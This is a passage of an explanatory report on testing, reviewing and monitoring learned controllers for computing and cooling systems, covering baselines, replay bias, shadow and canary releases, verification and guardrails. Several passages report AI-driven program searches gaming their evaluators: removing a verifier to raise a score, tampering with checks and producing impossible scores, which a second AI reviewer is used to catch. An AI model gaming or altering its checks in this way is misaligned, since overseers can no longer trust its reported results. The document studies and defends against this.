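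A second experiment on the same task varied how much feedback the evaluator gave the search. The search cut costs by 7.7% when given only the total cost, by 13.0% when given details of the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when given a full breakdown of every trace. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting, in which the search tailors its code to the particular traces it is given. They also suggest penalising long programs, which are more likely to contain hard-coded answers.

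Held-out traces don't protect against material that was already in a language model's training data. One search started from a random ordering of database transactions and arrived at the best published method. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the paper describing that method was in the model's training data. Rediscovering a good method does no harm, but a public benchmark may also have been in the training data, so a company's own recent records make a safer final test.

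Correctness checks establish whether the candidate did the work, for instance whether a load balancer scheduled every task. They should be separate from the score, because otherwise a candidate can improve its score by skipping tasks. The candidate should also be unable to alter the checks, since some programs tamper with their evaluators.

It helps to keep one measure out of the score that the search optimises. In a task about teams of AI programs that write software, the score penalised failures, including verification failures. One search responded by removing the verifying program from the team. The share of software tasks completed, which was not part of the score, fell from 53% for the previous version to 30%, below the original's 40%.

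Because faithful tests take a lot of resources, Cheng and colleagues recommend testing candidates in a cascade, starting with a rough cost model, then increasingly detailed simulators, then an emulator (software that imitates the real machines more closely), and finally the real system. An early test may reject a good candidate, which is then never reconsidered. In a network simulation where data transfers started at slightly random times, identical code got different scores. One search method gave a program a full test only if it first showed an improvement on a small sample, and this rejected 89–97% of proposals, some of them valid. Taking the median of several runs reduces this problem. Engineers could also send a few rejected candidates to the more faithful test to check whether the early one is discarding good candidates.

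When a score is used to guide a search, Cheng and colleagues advise giving broken programs a low score instead of zero, because they may contain useful ideas. In one run, a program exceeded its 600-second limit, but the repaired version took 2.6 seconds and was the best of the run. The test that approves a release should be stricter and fail any candidate that breaks a single rule.

### Better than what?

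A simulator measures how much better the candidate performs than another controller, called the baseline. The same candidate can look excellent or mediocre depending on the baseline, and many researchers have chosen one because it came with the simulator.

In a June 2026 study, Khilji and colleagues re-tested three influential learned systems: Decima, an earlier job-packing system called DeepRM, and the service-scaling controller, or autoscaler, that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published in 2019. Before running the tests, the team registered nine predictions, one for each system under each of three conditions. They predicted that each system's performance would fall more than its conventional rival's when measurements arrived late, when workloads contained more very large jobs, and when inputs had small hostile distortions. They tested each prediction on 30 matched runs or stretches of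 workload.

The autoscaler's advantage depended heavily on which conventional controller it was compared with, so the failure of seven of the nine predictions is weaker evidence for learning than it may seem. The table gives that advantage, in cost units, over the threshold rule supplied with the simulator and over the Kubernetes-style controller. A negative number means the conventional controller had the lower cost.

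| Condition | Against the supplied threshold rule | Against the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements 10 seconds old | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| More very long requests | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Distorted inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned autoscaler led by 965 units because the threshold rule broke down when its measurements were old. The rule kept adding copies because the measurements did not yet show the effect of those it had just added, and then it removed too many. It swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies, and the load repeatedly reached about three times what the running copies could handle. Kubernetes prevents this by ignoring deviations of less than 10% and delaying removals for five minutes. Khilji and colleagues tried eight settings of the Kubernetes-style controller. With old measurements, the learned autoscaler never led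 it by more than 62 units and lost to it at several settings.

DeepRM's lead over its rival came partly from how the test handled outdated decisions. When measurements were late, the rival did nothing in 68.6% of steps as a result. Handling outdated decisions differently cut the lead by 63%.

Decima did better, beating a stronger scheduler, which runs the job with the least remaining work first, in all four conditions. However, its published 21% improvement came from a test on 25 real machines, and the released software contains only the simulator and omits the strongest competing scheduler. Against the best competing scheduler included, Khilji and colleagues measured a lead of 3.0%. When measurements arrived late, Decima's result also depended on the length of the delay. At one shorter delay, a rule that divides the machines into fixed shares beat it in 24 of 30 runs.

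Khilji and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence cannot settle whether learning improves on the controllers operators use. They do not claim that reactive control, which responds to present conditions without forecasting, is better. Their study covers three systems, two of them from related teams, and relies on simulators that don't model how programs on shared machines slow each other down. They argue that a comparison between two controllers is still valid because both face the same conditions. That is true inside the simulator, but the ranking could change on real machines. In normal conditions the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 changes in each test period, compared with 56 for the threshold rule, and if changes disturb other programs, the simulator understates the harm they do.

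The published cost formula also gave those changes a weight of only 0.01, so they barely affected the total. Raising the weight to 0.30 increased the threshold rule's advantage from 99 to 487 units. Khilji and colleagues therefore want researchers to report missed service targets, overloads, long delays and the number of changes separately, so that each operator can apply its own weights.

Dongare and colleagues built RLTune, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the next job on a GPU cluster and a mathematical solver to choose where it runs. They trained it in simulation on 90% of the data in traces from Microsoft, Alibaba and Helios. They report up to 81% less queueing, up to 70% shorter completion times and up to 20% higher GPU use. They also ran it on a real cluster.

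A cut in waiting time of "up to 81%" would save very different amounts of time in different traces. The average wait in the Microsoft trace was 2,703 seconds, so an 81% cut would save about 36 minutes per job. In the Alibaba trace the average wait was 22 seconds, so the same cut would save about 18 seconds on jobs that ran for an hour and a half on average.

The baselines also vary in strength. Slurm is a relevant one because many GPU clusters use it, but its performance depends on its settings. In a small experiment in the RLTune paper, Slurm left several GPUs idle when it allowed only one job per machine and used more of them when jobs could share a machine. A learned scheduler compared with the one-job setting would get credit for an improvement that an administrator could achieve by changing an option. Two other baselines are learned schedulers designed for CPU clusters, so beating them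 on GPUs is less impressive.

The baselines listed in the RLTune paper's introduction do not include Gavel or Sia, two GPU schedulers that predict how each job will perform. Dongare and colleagues argue that cloud companies often lack the information needed for such predictions. That is a fair reason to design RLTune differently, but an operator who has the information would still want to see RLTune compared with Gavel and Sia.

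A fair baseline is usually the current controller, with its production safeguards and as much tuning as the candidate received. Adding a good simple rule as a second baseline takes little extra work and can show whether the learning was necessary.

### Why a recording can mislead

Replaying recorded workloads avoids the error of guessing what real demand looks like. But it introduces another source of error, because the recording contains jobs that people submitted under the old scheduler, and those people might have behaved differently under the new one.

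Suppose a cluster has 100 users. Each submits a five-minute job, studies the result for five minutes and submits the next. The old scheduler wastes so much capacity that the cluster finishes only 200 jobs an hour, so each job waits 20 minutes and each user submits one every half hour. The candidate scheduler can finish 400 jobs an hour. In a replay, it receives only the recorded 200 jobs an hour, so they hardly wait. In live use, people would get their results sooner and submit more jobs. The cluster would fill up again at 400 jobs an hour, or one job per user every 15 minutes, and each job would wait about five minutes.

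The candidate is still a large improvement, but the replay predicted that the cluster would be half empty. A manager who relied on that prediction might cancel an order for new machines. The bias can also hide a severe failure. If a candidate delays requests so long that users' programs give up and resend them, it will face a large number of repeat requests that the recording does not contain.

Replaying recorded data is safest for things that the controller cannot influence. A cooling controller does not affect the weather, so engineers can test it against a record of outdoor temperatures. Different settings would have produced different water temperatures, however, so engineers need a model to predict those, as well as users' reactions. They should vary the model's assumptions and check whether the candidate controller still performs better.

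### Estimating a new policy from old logs

If the old controller chose partly at random, engineers can use its logs to estimate what a different policy would have achieved. This is called off-policy evaluation. Its basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old controller did.

Suppose an old policy sends 80% of requests to server A and 20% to server B, choosing at random. Requests take 50 milliseconds on A and 30 on B, for an average of 46. A new policy would reverse the shares. Each logged request on A therefore gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and each on B gets 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Out of 100 logged requests, the estimate is

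(80 × 0.25 × 50 + 20 × 4 × 30) ÷ 100 = 34 milliseconds

which is the average that the new policy would produce if the servers' speeds stayed the same. That condition may fail, because server B would receive four times as many requests and could slow down. Reweighting the log cannot reveal what happens at a load the log never contains.

For a sequence of *T* decisions, the weight is a product:

w_i = [π_new(a₁|s₁) ÷ π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) ÷ π_old(a_T|s_T)]

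V(π_new) ≈ (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_nR_n) ÷ n

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, R_i is the total reward in logged sequence *i*, and *n* is the number of sequences. The estimate is correct on average if the log records the old probabilities accurately, the states include everything that influenced both the choice and the result, and the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take.

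Multiplying the weights across many decisions makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the new policy always picks one definite action at each decision, and the old policy picks the same one half the time. The chance that the old policy matched on all of twenty decisions is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Every sequence that doesn't match gets a weight of zero. A log of a million sequences will contain about one match on average, and there is a 39% chance that it contains none, in which case the estimated reward is zero. If it contains one match, the whole estimate depends on the reward from that sequence, multiplied by about a million.

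A busy scheduler could make twenty decisions in a second. A cooling controller that decides every five minutes needs 100 minutes to make that many, so a full year yields only about 5,000 separate twenty-decision sequences. Engineers can cap the largest weights, which introduces bias, or fill the gaps with a learned model, which relies on the model being right. The method works best for single decisions whose effects end quickly, such as choosing a server for one short request.

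It does not work at all for actions that the old controller never took, because the formula divides by zero. Luo and colleagues had this problem with their cooling plants. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from Trane's controller, which had rarely varied many of its settings.

The team instead tested its model against engineering knowledge. In one test, it started from a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F, raised and lowered the setting by half a degree in the model, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what experts expected. Such tests can reveal that a model makes implausible predictions, but they cannot show how much energy a good model will save.

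### Shadow mode and canary release

In shadow mode, the candidate receives the same live measurements as the controller in charge, and engineers record its decisions without carrying them out. This tests the software around the policy as much as the policy. Live data can arrive late, in the wrong units or not at all, and the candidate has to produce each decision in time. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues had one minute to turn measurements into a decision. A shadow run can also show how often a runtime filter would intervene.

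Its weakness is that the candidate's choices never affect the system. Suppose the candidate would put a job on machine 7, but the scheduler in charge puts it elsewhere. Machine 7 is still empty at the next decision, so the candidate may choose it again, and then again. From its log, it might seem that the candidate would pile ten jobs onto one machine, when in live use it would have chosen another machine after the first. The test can also make the candidate look better than it is, because the old scheduler keeps the system in a good state that the candidate might not have maintained.

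Engineers should therefore treat a shadow log as a list of separate disagreements, not as a performance record. Each large disagreement needs an explanation that someone who knows the system can accept. The shadow run should last long enough to include weekends, month-end peaks and at least one software update.

A canary release gives the candidate control of a small part of the system, such as a few hundred machines, while the old controller runs the rest for comparison. Engineers should choose the canary machines at random or match them with similar machines under the old controller, because machines picked for being quiet or well maintained will make the candidate look better than it is.

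A small canary can miss rare failures. Suppose a controller causes a serious failure once in every 10,000 machine-days. A canary of 100 machines running for two weeks covers 1,400 machine-days, so there is an 87% chance that no such failure occurs. If none does, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 0.2% per machine-day, using the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. For rare emergencies, operators have to rely mostly on simulated tests and hard limits.

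Some effects also appear only at full scale. A scheduler that moves work to the cheapest machines may do very well with 1% of the jobs, but would run out of cheap machines if it handled all of them. A canary can also improve its own results while making the rest of the system worse, for example by pushing slow jobs onto machines outside the test. Raising the scheduler's share of jobs in stages, perhaps from 1% to 5% to 25%, and measuring the whole system each time gives engineers a chance to notice both problems.

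### Two buildings on alternate days

A single cooling plant has no spare 1% to hand over to a new controller, so Luo and colleagues had their controller and Trane's run on alternate days. They tested at a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Alternating the controllers by day gives them similar weather and balances the demand they face. Each controller runs for whole days, which accounts for the daily pattern in demand. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also runs once on every day of the week over a fortnight, which accounts for the weekly pattern. A building stays warm or cool for a while after a handover, so the team discarded the two hours of data that followed each one. Slower effects could still carry over from one controller to the next.

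The days were never perfectly matched, so the team also grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. Suppose, as an invented example, that Trane's controller uses 100 kilowatts in cool hours and 200 in hot ones, while the learned controller uses 88 and 190. The true savings are 12% and 5%. If 70% of the learned controller's hours were cool but only 50% of Trane's were, their overall averages would be 118.6 and 150 kilowatts, an apparent saving of 21%. Comparing within groups and weighting by the total time, 60% cool and 40% hot, gives the correct figure of about 9%.

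The savings of about 9% and 13% are good evidence that the learned controller used less energy than Trane's at these two sites in that season, because the test was live and the comparison was with a commercial product. The team had also tuned Trane's controller while preparing the buildings, which made it stronger than usual, so savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. However, the mild weather is a reason to expect smaller savings, since the learned controller did best at one site when the weather was cool and the load was low.

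The exact percentages are less certain. Three months of alternation gives each controller about 45 days. Assuming daily energy use still varied by 10% after the adjustments, a measured saving of 9% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the gap between the two sites could be chance. Successive days also resemble each other, which would widen the margin.

Daily retraining and software fixes kept changing the controller, so the result is an average over many versions, and a buyer of the last one might do better or worse. At one site, the cumulative saving grew over time, which Luo and colleagues tentatively attribute to more data, the fixes or cooler autumn weather. The team could not work out which parts of the controller's design mattered, because testing each variation would have needed a separate long trial.

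Moving to full control usually ends this kind of comparison. When Alibaba extended its stock-ordering system to its whole range, it had to measure the benefit against a simulation of the old system. An organisation can avoid that by leaving a small random share of the work with the old controller. At a cooling plant, this could be one day in twenty. If the new controller saves 10%, those days cost about half a percent of the energy bill. They also keep the old controller in working order for when it is needed.

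## How do people review behaviour that nobody wrote?

Before a new controller takes over, somebody has to decide whether its unfamiliar choices are acceptable. A good test score isn't enough to decide this. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a load balancer that was actually faster and a program that left out some of the data both scored well. A reviewer can ask the author of hand-written code why a line is there, but a learned controller has no such author. The reviewer has to infer a reason from the controller's behaviour and then check whether that reason is right.

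### A review procedure

A reviewer can start with the decisions on which the new policy departs from the one people already trust:

1. Give both policies the same recorded situations and list their disagreements.
2. Group the disagreements by what changed, such as the type of machine or the order of the jobs.
3. For each group, measure the gain and ask which person or resource pays for it.
4. Write down an explanation and test it by changing one input.
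5. Accept the behaviour, forbid it with a constraint, or amend the objective.

The first step uses recorded situations because two policies that run separately soon face different queues, and many of their later disagreements then result from earlier ones. To measure how much a group of changes helps or hurts, engineers still have to let the simulator keep running.

The third step is useful because a scheduler cannot create processor time, so its gains come from wasting less, making somebody else wait, or using capacity held in reserve. If a gain seems to leave nobody worse off, the policy may have reduced waste, or the objective may have left out something that got worse.

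Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a day with a mean completion time of 30 minutes. In simulation, a new policy cuts the mean to 27 minutes, which saves 3,000 minutes in total. The reviewer finds three groups of changes.

| What the new policy does | Jobs that finish sooner | Jobs that finish later | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs jobs that read the same data one after another on one machine | 150, by 12 minutes | 100, by 3 minutes | 1,500 minutes |
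| Uses standby machines that the company keeps free for failures | 90, by 10 minutes | None | 900 minutes |
| Postpones long jobs while short ones are waiting | 200, by 6 minutes | 10, by 60 minutes | 600 minutes |

The policy probably pairs the jobs in the first group because the second job finds its data already in memory. To test this, the reviewer changes the recorded name of the data that the second job reads, and nothing else. If the policy still pairs the jobs, it is responding to something else, perhaps that they belong to the same user. The 12-minute saving comes from the simulator, so engineers should run a few pairs on a real machine. If the saving is real, the company can accept this behaviour.

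The second group looks best in the table because no job finishes later, but its saving comes from using up standby capacity. When the reviewer marks the standby machines as occupied, the 900-minute saving disappears, which confirms this explanation. Adding failures to the simulator might not stop the policy from using those machines. If one failure a month made 40 jobs wait two hours each, the loss would be 4,800 minutes, compared with 27,000 minutes saved over the month. If the company keeps the machines for its payroll, which has to finish on time regardless of the average, it should add a constraint that forbids the policy from using them.

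In the third group, ten long jobs from one research team each finish an hour later. The short jobs gain 1,200 minutes and the long ones lose 600, so the mean improves unless a minute of a long job's time is weighted at least twice as heavily as a minute of a short job's. The objective's owner has to set that weight. If they set it to three, the net saving of 600 minutes becomes a net loss of 600, and the engineers need to retrain the policy and review it again.

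If the company rules out the second and third groups, about 1,500 minutes of the saving remain and the mean is 28.5 minutes. These figures are only estimates, because jobs that can no longer use the standby machines go back to the ordinary queue and may delay others, so the engineers should run the simulation again with the new rules.

Changing only one input can also create an impossible situation, such as one input showing an empty queue while another shows 50 jobs waiting. The policy's response would reveal little about how it behaves in normal operation, so the reviewer should change linked inputs together.

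### Readable code and the Borg rule

Reviewing is easier when the policy is a short piece of code, and Google's scheduling rule for Borg is the best-known example. AlphaEvolve, which found the rule, uses a fast language model to propose many changes and a more capable one to contribute occasional better ideas. Engineers can test the programs in a cascade and also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as simplicity, and to discard programs that fall short.

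Google DeepMind describes the rule as simple and reported in May 2025 that it had been in production for over a year. The company says the rule recovers 0.7% of computing resources, which would equal the capacity of 700 machines in a fleet of 100,000 identical ones.

A rule for placing jobs can recover capacity by stranding less of it. Suppose a job needs two processors and 16 GB of memory. Machine A has four processors and 16 GB free, and machine B has two processors and 16 GB free. On A, the job would use all the memory and leave two processors that no other job could use. On B, it would fit exactly, and A could still take another job.

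Google DeepMind says human-readable code is easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Its announcement includes no measurements of these advantages, but they are plausible for a short rule. If Borg puts a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can calculate each machine's score by hand, find the term responsible and edit it. With a neural network, the engineer would usually have to change the training and produce a new network, which might also behave differently in situations that had caused no trouble.

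Borg's design also makes the review easier. Borg applies the hard limits before it scores machines, so a poor scoring rule could waste capacity but could not make it choose a machine without enough room.

Reviewers cannot tell everything a rule will do by reading it, because its effects depend on which jobs arrive. Ling and colleagues explain that one of Borg's packing algorithms tries to leave processors, memory and storage free in combinations that match expected demand. A new rule could leave less capacity stranded today, but leave the free capacity in combinations that tomorrow's jobs cannot use. Ding and Wang's rule for moving services away from lightly used machines was easy to read but performed very badly in simulation.

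Generated code can also be too long to review by reading. Bäuerle and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve experiments can produce tens of thousands of programs, many thousands of lines long. The mathematicians in their study found it inefficient to judge progress by reading a program of over 1,000 lines. They mostly looked at score charts, the mathematical objects that the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. Short AI-written summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine. Some mathematicians let an experiment run longer to see whether a simpler solution would appear.

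Clear code doesn't always show a reviewer why a change works. For example, Google DeepMind published a change to a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. The change adds random noise in several places, a penalty for large values and a limit that rises and falls every 2,000 steps. Comments explain most of the additions, but a reader can't tell which of them improved the program. Engineers can find out by removing one addition at a time and rerunning the test.

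People have to judge a 1,000-line scheduler mainly by its behaviour, which makes it closer to a neural network than to a short rule. But engineers can still search its text for things it should never contain, such as a reference to the evaluator.

### Explaining a network's decisions

Engineers can use explanation methods to estimate how much each input contributed to a neural network's decision. Fischer and colleagues tried two of these methods on the learned scheduler for the German appliance factory.

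DeepSHAP divides the difference between a particular output and the average output among the inputs:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the average output and each remaining φ is the contribution of one of the *M* inputs. Suppose the scheduler chooses product 5 with probability 0.6 on average, but 0.9 in one situation. The method might attribute +0.20 to having just made product 5, +0.15 to its low stock and −0.05 to the low stock of product 8. These contributions add up to the difference of 0.3.

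The other method, Input × Gradient, multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input:

contribution of x_i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

where S is the output. It is quick to calculate, but an input of zero always gets a contribution of zero. If a product has run out, its stock level would appear to have no influence, although that may be exactly why the scheduler chose to make it.

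Fischer and colleagues wrote down what they expected before they applied the methods. Low stock and high demand should make the scheduler more likely to choose a product, because it is trained to avoid shortages. Having just made a product should make it more likely to choose the same one again, because that saves setup work. They then checked these expectations against the explanations for about 100 decisions.

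DeepSHAP and Input × Gradient both matched the two expectations for product 5, which the scheduler made most often. With Input × Gradient, the largest contributions were −0.17 from product 5's own stock, +0.12 from the stock of product 8 and +0.10 from having just made product 5. The results were weak for product 7, which the scheduler rarely made. In a second test week, when the scheduler made only two products, DeepSHAP matched the expectations again but Input × Gradient gave contradictory results.

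Production planners are unlikely to find dozens of such plots useful, and Fischer and colleagues note that the idea behind DeepSHAP may be hard to communicate. They suggest giving planners plain-language versions of the expectations that passed the check and asking whether these sound right. A planner can easily judge a statement such as "the scheduler switches to a product when its stock is low".

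The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The data were synthetic, and the team had to rebuild the network because the original did not work with the explanation software. The team also examined the scheduler's decisions before writing the two expectations, which can predict opposite results, so many possible results would have counted as a match. For example, if high stock made a product less likely to be chosen, that would fit the aim of avoiding shortages, but saving setup work could explain the opposite effect.

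In a stricter test, the reviewer would predict a particular decision, for example that the scheduler will stay with product 5 while the stock of product 8 will last four hours, and switch when it will last only one. Checking this requires only the scheduler, not an explanation method.

Even if a controller's explanations perfectly match what the reviewer expected, the reward may still be flawed. A controller that exploits a flawed reward responds to the inputs that the reward makes important, so its explanations would match too.

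### Proving what a policy will do

A reviewer can try only some of the situations a controller might face. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every situation in a defined range. Engineers state the question as a search for a counterexample:

is there an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true?

N is the network, P describes the situations of interest and Q describes the behaviour that should not occur. If the software proves that no input matching P produces an output matching Q, the network never behaves that way in those situations. Otherwise, the software can produce an example of such an input for engineers to examine.

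In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied this to DeepRM, one of the learned schedulers that Khilji and colleagues later re-tested. Their version managed ten processors and ten units of memory, and at each step it could start one of five queued jobs or wait. It should prefer to wait when no resources are free, but not when resources are free and the queue is full of small jobs.

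Amir and colleagues report that an earlier tool, from Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), had proved the first property and found counterexamples to the second. The newer tool showed within seconds that these counterexamples were not rare exceptions. Whenever the five jobs are identical, DeepRM gives a higher probability to starting the second job in the queue than to waiting, however busy the machines are. It had therefore passed the first check for the wrong reason, since waiting is never its most likely action with such a queue. A filter could block the impossible requests, but a reviewer would still want to know that this choice does not depend on how busy the machines are.

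Some properties concern a series of decisions. To prove that a system cannot remain in a bad condition forever, the tool looks for *k* bad states in a row:

T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(x_{k−1}, x_k), with every x_i bad

where T(x, y) means that state y can follow state x. If no such series exists from any starting point, the system must reach a good state at least once in every *k* steps. Amir and colleagues used this method on Aurora, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They proved that if the network stays congested, Aurora will eventually slow down. The proof used *k* = 5 and took about four and a half hours on a six-core desktop computer. For a scheduler, a similar property might be that no job waits forever, but proving it would require a model of which jobs can arrive.

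Aurora's network was tiny, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 neurons. Amir and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing tools could not verify industrial networks with millions of parameters. Verifying behaviour over more steps is also harder, because the tool has to include a copy of the network for each step. A proof covers only one trained version, so an organisation that retrains its controller daily would need a new proof each time.

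Each newly trained controller needs its own review, even if it scores about the same as one already reviewed. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned about the same reward. Some copies failed to slow down when the ratio of data sent to data received had varied by a factor of at least two, and others failed to slow down when that ratio passed a fixed level.

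*Correctness Learning* (2025) describes a way to verify schedules instead of the network. The method uses formal logic to check how a schedule allocates and releases shared resources, so the size of the network matters less. It also finds patterns in good past schedules and rewards the learned scheduler for matching them. This reward could help prevent strange behaviour, but it could also discourage good schedules unlike any that people have used before.

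### Using a second AI program as a reviewer

Automated search can generate far more programs than people can inspect, so some systems use AI to review them. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada tested this in a system called Vesper, described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). After each program receives a score, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The search cannot build on programs that the reviewer rejects.

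The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Two OpenAI models wrote the programs, and the cheaper one, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, did all the reviewing. Each setting had two runs and the same total budget.

| Model that wrote the programs | Reviewer | Programs per run | Share rejected | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
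| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without the reviewer, the stronger model's search recorded scores above ten billion, which are plainly false. Adding the reviewer eliminated these scores but did not improve the best valid result, probably because reviewing used part of the budget and left the search with about a quarter fewer programs.

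When the agents could also consult a record of earlier attempts, the reviewer rejected 16.6% of the stronger model's programs, and the best score was slightly lower with the reviewer than without it. Ishibashi and colleagues say that detection improved the stronger model's results, but their published best scores do not show this, and two runs per setting are too few to measure a small effect.

The reviewer's error rate is also unreported. The reviewer rejected nothing from the weaker model, which might mean that there were no exploits or that it missed them. The weaker model's unreviewed runs produced no impossible scores, so blatant exploits are unlikely, but the reviewer could have missed subtle ones.

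A simple calculation can catch blatant cases with less effort. Ten machines running at normal speed need at least an hour to finish 600 minutes of work, so any schedule that appears to finish sooner must be false. Unlike a threshold based on the best result so far, this limit cannot reject a real breakthrough.

AlphaEvolve's critique agent checks for known exploits before the search begins, while the user tries out the evaluator in a short local test. Fixing a flaw at this stage is quick, whereas a full search can run for days. However, Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well such tools work.

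Even an accurate AI reviewer can miss the exploit that scores highest. Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs, of which 80 are exploits, and the reviewer catches 90% of the exploits but wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine programs. It removes 72 exploits and 46 genuine programs, so only 8 of the remaining 882 programs, less than 1%, are exploits. But the search picks the program with the highest score, and exploits often score highest. The chosen program is therefore much more likely to be an exploit than a typical remaining program, so a person should review it even when the AI reviewer has approved it.

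## What should be watched in live use, and when should control be taken back?

A controller that passes its tests and reviews can still fail months later because customers change their habits, a sensor drifts or a software update alters one of its inputs. It needs continued monitoring, but a busy scheduler makes decisions too quickly for people to monitor it unaided. Engineers therefore use guardrails, which monitor a property of the running system and respond automatically when the system violates it. A runtime filter checks an action before the system carries it out, whereas a guardrail usually tracks the system's behaviour over seconds or minutes. This lets it detect problems that no single action reveals, but some harm may already have happened by then.

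### Six properties and four responses

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common scheme for guardrails on learned policies in operating systems. Its six properties cover what enters the model, what the model decides and what happens to the system.

| Where to look | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | They resemble the training data | Request sizes stay within the range that training covered |
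| Decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | A slightly noisy measurement does not change the outcome |
| Decisions | Each decision is legal | The model never allocates more memory than the machine has |
| Behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A learned cache does better than one that discards items at random |
| Behaviour | The model saves more time than it uses | Making a prediction takes less time than the prediction saves |
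| Behaviour | Every task gets a fair turn | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

Some of the properties give earlier warning than others. Unfamiliar inputs may appear before any harm, or never cause any, but a long wait means somebody is already affected. The properties also reveal different faults. If a controller kept postponing the ten-minute job in the busy queue, each decision would be legal and the average would look excellent, but the job's wait would violate the last property.

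Engineers also choose when to check each property. A check that decisions are valid should run every time the model makes one, since a single impossible allocation can do damage. A check on average delay can run on a timer, which uses less computing power.

The scheme has four responses. The mildest is to report the violation, which suits early signs such as a shift in the inputs. The system can also replace the learned policy with the one it used before. Saxena and colleagues note that most operating-system policies rely on little history, so the old one can usually take over at once. Retraining the model addresses the cause but takes time, and a malicious program could trigger it by feeding the model strange inputs. The last response is to deprioritise or stop some tasks to free resources. Saxena and colleagues consider this drastic and recommend it for cases where the old policy cannot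 take over. It also disrupts the work of task owners who did not cause the fault.

### One guardrail on a storage system

Their worked example uses LinnOS, a research system in which a small neural network predicts whether a solid-state drive will respond to a request quickly. If the network predicts a slow response, LinnOS sends the request to another drive with a copy of the data. A wrong "fast" prediction leaves the request waiting at a slow drive, and enough of these errors can cancel the model's benefit.

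Every second, the guardrail checks the share of wrong "fast" predictions. If that share exceeds 5%, the guardrail turns the model off and the storage system returns to its default behaviour. In the published plot, average delay then falls and stays below that of a copy of LinnOS without the guardrail.

That plot is the paper's only experimental evidence. It shows that the idea can work, but not how often the guardrail would turn off a model that was working well, or whether 5% suits other workloads. The published rule also has no condition for turning the model back on. If the model makes no predictions while it is off, operators can't use its error rate to judge whether it has recovered.

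### SOL, and what happens when engineers break the model

Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) judged in *SOL* that learning could benefit about 35% of the 77 kinds of agent, or small management program, that run on Microsoft Azure's servers. Some of these agents would have to learn on the server itself, beside customers' virtual machines, because conditions there change within milliseconds. Engineers can't fully test these agents in advance because they don't know what customers will run.

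SOL is a framework for building these agents. It separates the model, which learns and predicts, from the actuator, which changes the server's settings and keeps working if the model is late or broken. Developers have to supply several safeguards:

- a check on each reading before the model learns from it;
- a regular check on the model's accuracy, which makes SOL withhold the model's predictions while it fails;
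- an expiry time for every prediction, after which the actuator takes a cautious default action;
- a check on the results for customers or the server, which does not depend on the model's own state;
- a clean-up function that stops the agent and restores normal settings.

Operators can run the clean-up function whether the agent is running normally, has crashed or has stopped responding, and they don't need to know how the agent works. Running the function twice does no harm, which is useful when several people respond to the same incident.

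One of the team's agents decides when to overclock a processor, or run it faster than its nominal speed. This helps programs that do a lot of calculation, but wastes power on programs that mostly wait for a disk. Every second, the agent uses reinforcement learning to choose a speed of 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz. The team deliberately broke the agent's model so that it always chose the highest speed. On a disk-bound program, power use rose by 268% without the accuracy check and by 18% with it. Some of the remaining increase may come from exploration, because the agent keeps trying random speeds while SOL withholds the model's choices.

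The team also tested other faults and two more agents, one that lends customers' idle processor cores to other work and one that moves rarely used data to slower memory.

| Fault or difficulty | Measure | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclocking model always picks the top speed | Extra power | 268% | 18% |
| Overclocking predictions arrive 30 seconds late | Extra power | 36% | 3% |
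| 5% of the overclocking agent's readings are impossible | Lost performance | 17% | None |
| Core-lending model learns from misleading data | Increase in customers' slowest response times | Up to 40% | Well below 10% |
| Memory workload keeps changing abruptly | Time within target | 66% | 90% |

In the core-lending case, the data was misleading when a customer was using every available core. Those readings don't show how many more cores the customer would have used, so a model that learns from them underestimates demand. The safeguard therefore discards them.

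The memory agent shows why it helps to check both the model's accuracy and the system's results. The results check quickly corrected sudden problems, but when the model stayed inaccurate for a while, that check alone took several minutes to bring the system back within its target. The accuracy check kept this from happening by stopping the bad predictions from taking effect.

These are good tests of whether the safeguards respond to the faults they were built for, but they are weaker evidence about live use, because the team ran them on one server and created the faults itself. The 268% also depends on the workload, since a data-storage program that benefited from overclocking still did well with the same broken model. Injected faults can't show how often the safeguards would interfere needlessly across a large and varied fleet.

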